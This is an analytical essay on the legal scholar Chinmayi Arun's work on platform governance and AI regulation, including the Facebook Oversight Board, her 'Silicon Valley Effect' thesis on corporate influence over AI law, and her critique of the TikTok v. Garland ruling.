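The Board's best-known case came a year later, after Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely in January 2021. In May the Board found the suspension justified but the open-ended penalty arbitrary, and gave Facebook six months to reconsider it. In her outline of an essay on the decision, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Facebook Oversight Board's Decision on Trump Ban in a Global Context* (2021), Arun stressed that the Board could have read the questions before it narrowly or broadly. A narrow reading would concern only one American's account, while a broad one would concern how Facebook treats political leaders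 everywhere, so the answer would matter even in countries whose leaders the Board had never discussed.

Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, later credited the Board with real independence from Meta and with meaningful reforms to the company's moderation. On this evidence, Arun was right that the experiment would be worth watching. Douek's title, however, casts doubt on the legitimacy Arun hoped the Board would seek.

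### *Facebook's Faces*

Arun drew these arguments together in an essay for the *Harvard Law Review Forum* in March 2022. Arun thought the terms "Facebook", "the state" and "users" were all too simple, though people often write as if Facebook were one actor with one will that bargains with the other two. According to the essay's opening, in the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook's Faces*, Facebook has different teams with different goals, and they deal with different ministries, scholars and civil society groups. Its employees also differ in their sympathies and power. The company therefore holds several "regulatory conversations" (a phrase from the regulatory theory Arun had studied in London) at once.

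When a government asks Facebook to remove a post about Kashmir, the employees who deal with the ministry may want to stay on good terms with it, while the colleagues who write the speech rules have been consulting human rights groups and want the post to stay up. The outcome can depend on which team handles the request. This will baffle a critic who assumes that Facebook has a single policy on Kashmir. An activist who knows about the second team can contact it directly.

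Three years earlier, Arun had distinguished among the groups covered by the term "the South," which hid differences of power between them. The essay takes the same approach to companies. States and publics vary greatly in their influence over Facebook, and she wanted a theory that also accounted for those the company can ignore.

However, a company with many faces may be harder to hold responsible. A user whose post has disappeared cannot sue a team, and the law treats a corporation as a single person partly so that it cannot blame its own departments. Senior executives can also overrule everyone below them. Arun's account is compatible with both points, but it is more useful for explaining why Facebook behaves inconsistently than for deciding who should pay when the company does harm.

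## Executive director of the Information Society Project

Arun was executive director of the Information Society Project by 2022, when a speaker biography for an event listed her in that role. She had earlier been a resident fellow there.

Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law, founded the ISP in 1997 and is still its director. According to Stanford Law School's *Jack Balkin*, he also runs two other Yale programmes, one on free expression and one on law and the media. He presumably leaves much of the ISP's everyday work to the executive director. The Berkman Klein Center says that Arun convenes the Law and Technology Lectures and the Ideas Lunches, and leads the resident and affiliated fellows.

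At an Ideas Lunch in October 2025, Christopher Ali of Penn State University gave a talk on broadband policy. The Yale Information Society Project offered the video link only to its fellows, which suggests that the lunches are partly for them. In *Nikolas Guggenberger, New Executive Director of the Yale Information Society Project*, a 2019 interview in The Politic, Guggenberger said that most fellows were lawyers, but that they also included political scientists and journalists. Some studied autonomous weapons, and others the First Amendment or social media in the Global South.

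The executive director also teaches and does research. Eddan Katz, the first to hold the post, taught cyberlaw and founded the Access to Knowledge initiative, according to the World Economic Forum's *Eddan Katz*. Rebecca Crootof, a later executive director, taught a course on regulating disruptive technologies, according to Just Security's *Rebecca Crootof*. Nikolas Guggenberger was to oversee a project on the digital public sphere and continue his work on platforms and antitrust, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nikolas Guggenberger named Executive Director of Information Society Project* (2019). He has since become an assistant professor at the University of Houston, and Arun probably succeeded him directly. She has taught AI Law and Policy at Yale and written mainly about the power of AI companies.

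### The Silicon Valley Effect

Arun's largest work from this period is an article she drafted in 2023–24, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Silicon Valley Effect* (2025). In the article, also titled *The Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun (2025) used the phrase to mean the influence of the biggest technology companies on AI's "legal order", which includes both national regulation and treaties. She argued that the leading AI companies shape these rules to protect their business, and that they also shape how regulators talk about AI, which draws attention away from the harm their practices do to people. She thought that scholars had underestimated this influence.

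The name plays on the "Brussels Effect", the title of an earlier book by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford about the European Union's power to set rules for people outside it. The EU is a large market with strict rules, and companies that sell there usually sell elsewhere too. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that this can produce a "de facto" effect, in which a company follows the European rule even where no law requires it. Foreign governments may also copy the rule into their own law.

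If the EU required every chatbot to tell users that they are talking to a machine, a company might find it cheaper to put the notice in all its products than to maintain a separate European version, so users in Nairobi would see it too. This is the Brussels Effect, in which a company carries a government's rule abroad. Under the Silicon Valley Effect, the company itself is the source of the rule, which will probably be weaker. The company would persuade Kenyan officials, before they had drafted anything, that a voluntary code was enough, and then cite Kenya's example to the next government considering a law.

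Scholars have also described a "Beijing Effect". *The Beijing Effect* identifies Chinese technology companies as its main drivers, because they supply telecommunications and online commerce to a growing number of countries. This central role for companies is closer to Arun's idea, but differs from it in that the Chinese party-state keeps some control over them.

Bradford's next book, which Tech Policy Press' *Digital Empires* discusses, was about the global contest to regulate technology. Arun has borrowed its title too, writing on Bluesky that Silicon Valley operates like "a fourth digital empire", alongside the United States, China and the EU. It is not obvious that the companies should count as a separate empire. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* treats their "outsized role in governing the digital society" as a feature of the American-led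 order. Counting them separately makes sense only if their aims can differ from those of the United States.

### How companies influence law

Arun (2024) had described much of the mechanism a few months earlier in *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. She recalled her first coffee with Facebook's head of public policy in India. The policy head had led the policy practice of a powerful law firm and was friendly with judges and ministers, but worked from a shared office with one assistant. A couple of years later she had a suite in a luxury hotel and a growing team of experienced lawyers. Within five years the team filled its own office in central Delhi.

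Arun's explanation starts with competition, which makes companies cut costs and look for new markets once they reach the limits of the old ones. Laws differ from country to country, so a company can place each activity where the law restricts it least. It can hire workers to label data for AI systems where labor protections are weaker, and sell a product banned in one country elsewhere. Companies also try to influence the law by lobbying governments and cultivating local elites and civil society groups that may help. Microsoft, for example, has an office at the United Nations.

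They also influence what regulators worry about, which may matter more than lobbying over any particular clause. Arun complained that policy debates about AI usually ignore the labour and materials that go into it. Her main example was the Kenyan workers hired by the outsourcing company Sama to label toxic text for OpenAI's ChatGPT. They earned less than two dollars an hour for reading abusive and disturbing material, and said the mental health support was inadequate. A regulator concerned only with chatbots' responses to users would overlook these workers.

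She gave other examples of companies treating poorer countries as places to experiment. Microsoft apparently tested Sydney, its Bing chatbot, in India and ignored Indian users' reports of disturbing conversations until a *New York Times* columnist described his own. In the Argentine province of Salta, a government ministry worked with Microsoft on a system to predict which girls were likely to become pregnant as teenagers. Critics asked why the project covered only girls and women, and what officials planned to do with the predictions.

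These are good examples of companies taking advantage of weak protection, but they do not show that the companies made the protection weak, which is the harder half of the thesis. Kenya's labour law may have left data workers exposed for reasons that had nothing to do with OpenAI. More convincing evidence would come from following one bill through a legislature and comparing each draft with what the companies had asked for. The story about Facebook's Delhi office comes closer, because it shows a company spending heavily on access. But access did not always bring success. In 2016 India's telecom regulator banned the kind of pricing that Facebook's Free Basics depended on.

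Arun called this pattern "corporate imperialism". She was partly answering Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, whose term "data colonialism" describes an economy that turns human life into data and uses it as raw material. She found the idea useful but wanted to focus more on companies and the pressures on them, and less on states. The word "imperialism" can make the companies sound more unified than she thinks they are. In the same essay, she repeated her earlier argument that a company contains different teams, and that outsiders can strengthen the ones whose job is to reduce harm.

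### What Arun wants states to do

Arun thinks a country cannot solve the problem alone, because the company can still develop the same harmful product elsewhere if one country passes a strict law. She wants strong states to agree on harmonised rules that are made in the public interest and apply across borders.

Arun gave richer countries a selfish reason to take part. The United States lets manufacturers export pesticides that farmers may not use at home, and some of the chemicals come back on imported food. She expected something similar to happen with AI. Some governments once listed Nelson Mandela as a terrorist, and a system trained on an old list might still flag him and the people connected with him. Once other developers build on that data, the error can reach countries that never made it. The comparison is fair for shared datasets and models. It is less help to the Kenyan data workers,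 whose low pay doesn't harm American users, so any case for protecting them has to rest on concern for the workers themselves.

Harmonisation also raises the question of who writes the rules. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, uses language much like Arun's against a different target, calling the export of European digital law "regulatory imperialism". It argues that this raises costs for local firms and makes it harder for them to compete with Western ones, and it recommends flexible rules that suit each country's interests.

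Arun could reply that flexible national rules let a company choose the weakest. The criticism is still awkward for her, because in 2019 she insisted that AI should suit local conditions. If the EU and the US drafted a harmonised rule, they could ignore Kenya as thoroughly as any company does. The two positions are compatible if the common rules set only a minimum that countries can add to, as she had earlier wanted human rights law to do. Poorer countries would still need a real say in setting that minimum.

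Cooperation of this kind has some precedent. Guggenberger told The Politic that the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules on financial crime, had produced far more uniform law than existed in privacy, free speech or antitrust. He thought it could be an example for other fields, but doubted that governments would agree on as much in them. AI looks like one of the harder cases because the countries that would have to cooperate are also competing to have the leading companies.

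### Do states still command companies?

A sceptic could accept all of this evidence and still say that Arun has the relationship backwards. On this view, companies lobby because governments have the power. A legislature can tax a company, break it up or ban its product, while a company has no such powers over a legislature. A government that passes a permissive law has chosen to do so, perhaps because it wants the investment, and the way to change the law is to replace the government.

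Arun does not deny that states have this power, but she argues that they may not keep the will to use it. Companies influence domestic as well as foreign policy, so a government's apparently free choice may already reflect their views. They also accumulate power over time, while regulators can weaken quickly. She wrote that even "strong" states are "one election away from vulnerability." In November 2025 she posted on Bluesky that she did not enjoy being right that the effect would eventually overpower strong jurisdictions too.

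This is a reasonable warning to anyone who relies on a single regulator, but it is difficult to test as a prediction. A government that stands firm against the companies doesn't refute it, because the election that makes that government give way may not have happened yet. The thesis would be stronger if it specified which governments will give way, on what, and how soon.

The American law against TikTok is a useful test, though Arun has not used it as one. Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up the app or lose access to the United States, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. TikTok's 170 million registered American users did not protect the company from the law. President Trump then approved a deal to transfer the American business to new owners, and the US Treasury secretary said China had approved it as well.

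This seems to support the sceptic, since a large and popular company lost to a state, but the result was less severe than most people had expected. ByteDance licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new owners instead of selling it. In *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure*, Arun (2026) quoted a lawyer who had defended the law but now doubted whether the deal addressed the security risks. ByteDance may have had some bargaining power, although the Chinese government's interest in the deal could explain the outcome just as well.

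The case also provides little evidence about the companies Arun has in mind. ByteDance was foreign, and an investor group led by Oracle, an American company, took over the business. Congress might be much less firm with Google or Meta. But the case does count against the picture of companies as an empire of their own, because when two powerful governments both cared about the result, they seem to have settled it between them.

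### *TikTok v. Garland* and foreign platforms

Arun was interested in the case for the Supreme Court's reasoning about speech. The government had given two main reasons for the law: China might collect Americans' data through the app, and it might manipulate what they saw. The Court relied on the first. It treated the law as a regulation of conduct and found that it passed "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

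Arun argued that they had greatly underestimated the burden. They counted the effect on TikTok's users, but in her view the app also affected people who had never opened it. Its videos circulate on other platforms, and Instagram changed its design to compete. She therefore called TikTok "communicative infrastructure", meaning something that many people use for many purposes and that shapes how they talk to one another. She admitted that TikTok's lawyers had not argued the case this way before the Court.

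Arun wanted to extend a 1965 precedent, *Lamont v. Postmaster General*. The Post Office had held back an American's copy of *Peking Review*, a Chinese news magazine, under a law that made people take extra steps to receive "communist propaganda". The Supreme Court struck the law down. Lawyers usually read the case as protecting a right to receive foreign ideas. Arun thought it also protected the means of receiving them, in this case the mail, and that Americans should have a similar right to foreign apps.

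Arun argued that a forced sale would do harm even though the app would survive, because the owner is part of what makes an app distinctive. Twitter changed visibly after Elon Musk bought it, and WhatsApp's founders were reportedly unhappy with what Facebook did to their product. TikTok grew out of a fiercely competitive Chinese market for short videos, and an American owner would develop it differently.

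However, this argument also helps the government. If an owner can steer what millions of people see and whom they meet, it matters a great deal whether that owner answers to the Chinese Communist Party. The lower court had accepted the government's view that TikTok would manipulate content in the United States if China asked it to. A reader of *Peking Review* knew what he was getting and could see the whole magazine, but nobody can inspect a TikTok feed in the same way.

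Arun objected to using foreign ownership as a stand-in for danger, since American companies also have foreign markets to protect and could threaten national security. She preferred rules for all large platforms, foreign or American, including antitrust law, duties of loyalty to users, and interoperability, which lets people on one service communicate with people on another. Congress could then add specific security rules. Her approach addresses concentrated power well but is less convincing on data, because ByteDance would still be subject to Chinese law, and a duty of loyalty in an American statute might not stop it from obeying an order from Beijing.

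Arun's concern in both the essay and an article from a year earlier is the dominance of a few American firms, though the essay may look like a reversal because the article urged states to control technology companies. She thinks the big Chinese platforms are the only ones that currently offer Americans an alternative, so removing them would strengthen Silicon Valley companies. She wants governments to limit what every large platform can do, but is suspicious when they choose which platforms may exist.

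### Current work

Arun has articles forthcoming in the *Cornell Law Review* and the *Texas Law Review*, according to the Berkman Klein Center, which does not give their titles. The center says she now writes about the most advanced AI as well as social media, and draws on tort, constitutional and transnational law. Tort law governs who must compensate whom for an injury, a question her essay on Facebook's many faces left largely open.

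The Center also scheduled a public conversation between Arun and Matt Botvinick for 19 November 2026. Botvinick is a neuroscientist and AI researcher at the AI company Anthropic and a senior fellow at Yale Law School. The subject was his new book, *AI and Political Freedom* (2026), in which he argues that stopping the retreat from democratic values requires stronger democratic institutions and, in the end, new ways for citizens to take part in government. The Center's listing does not record what the two said.
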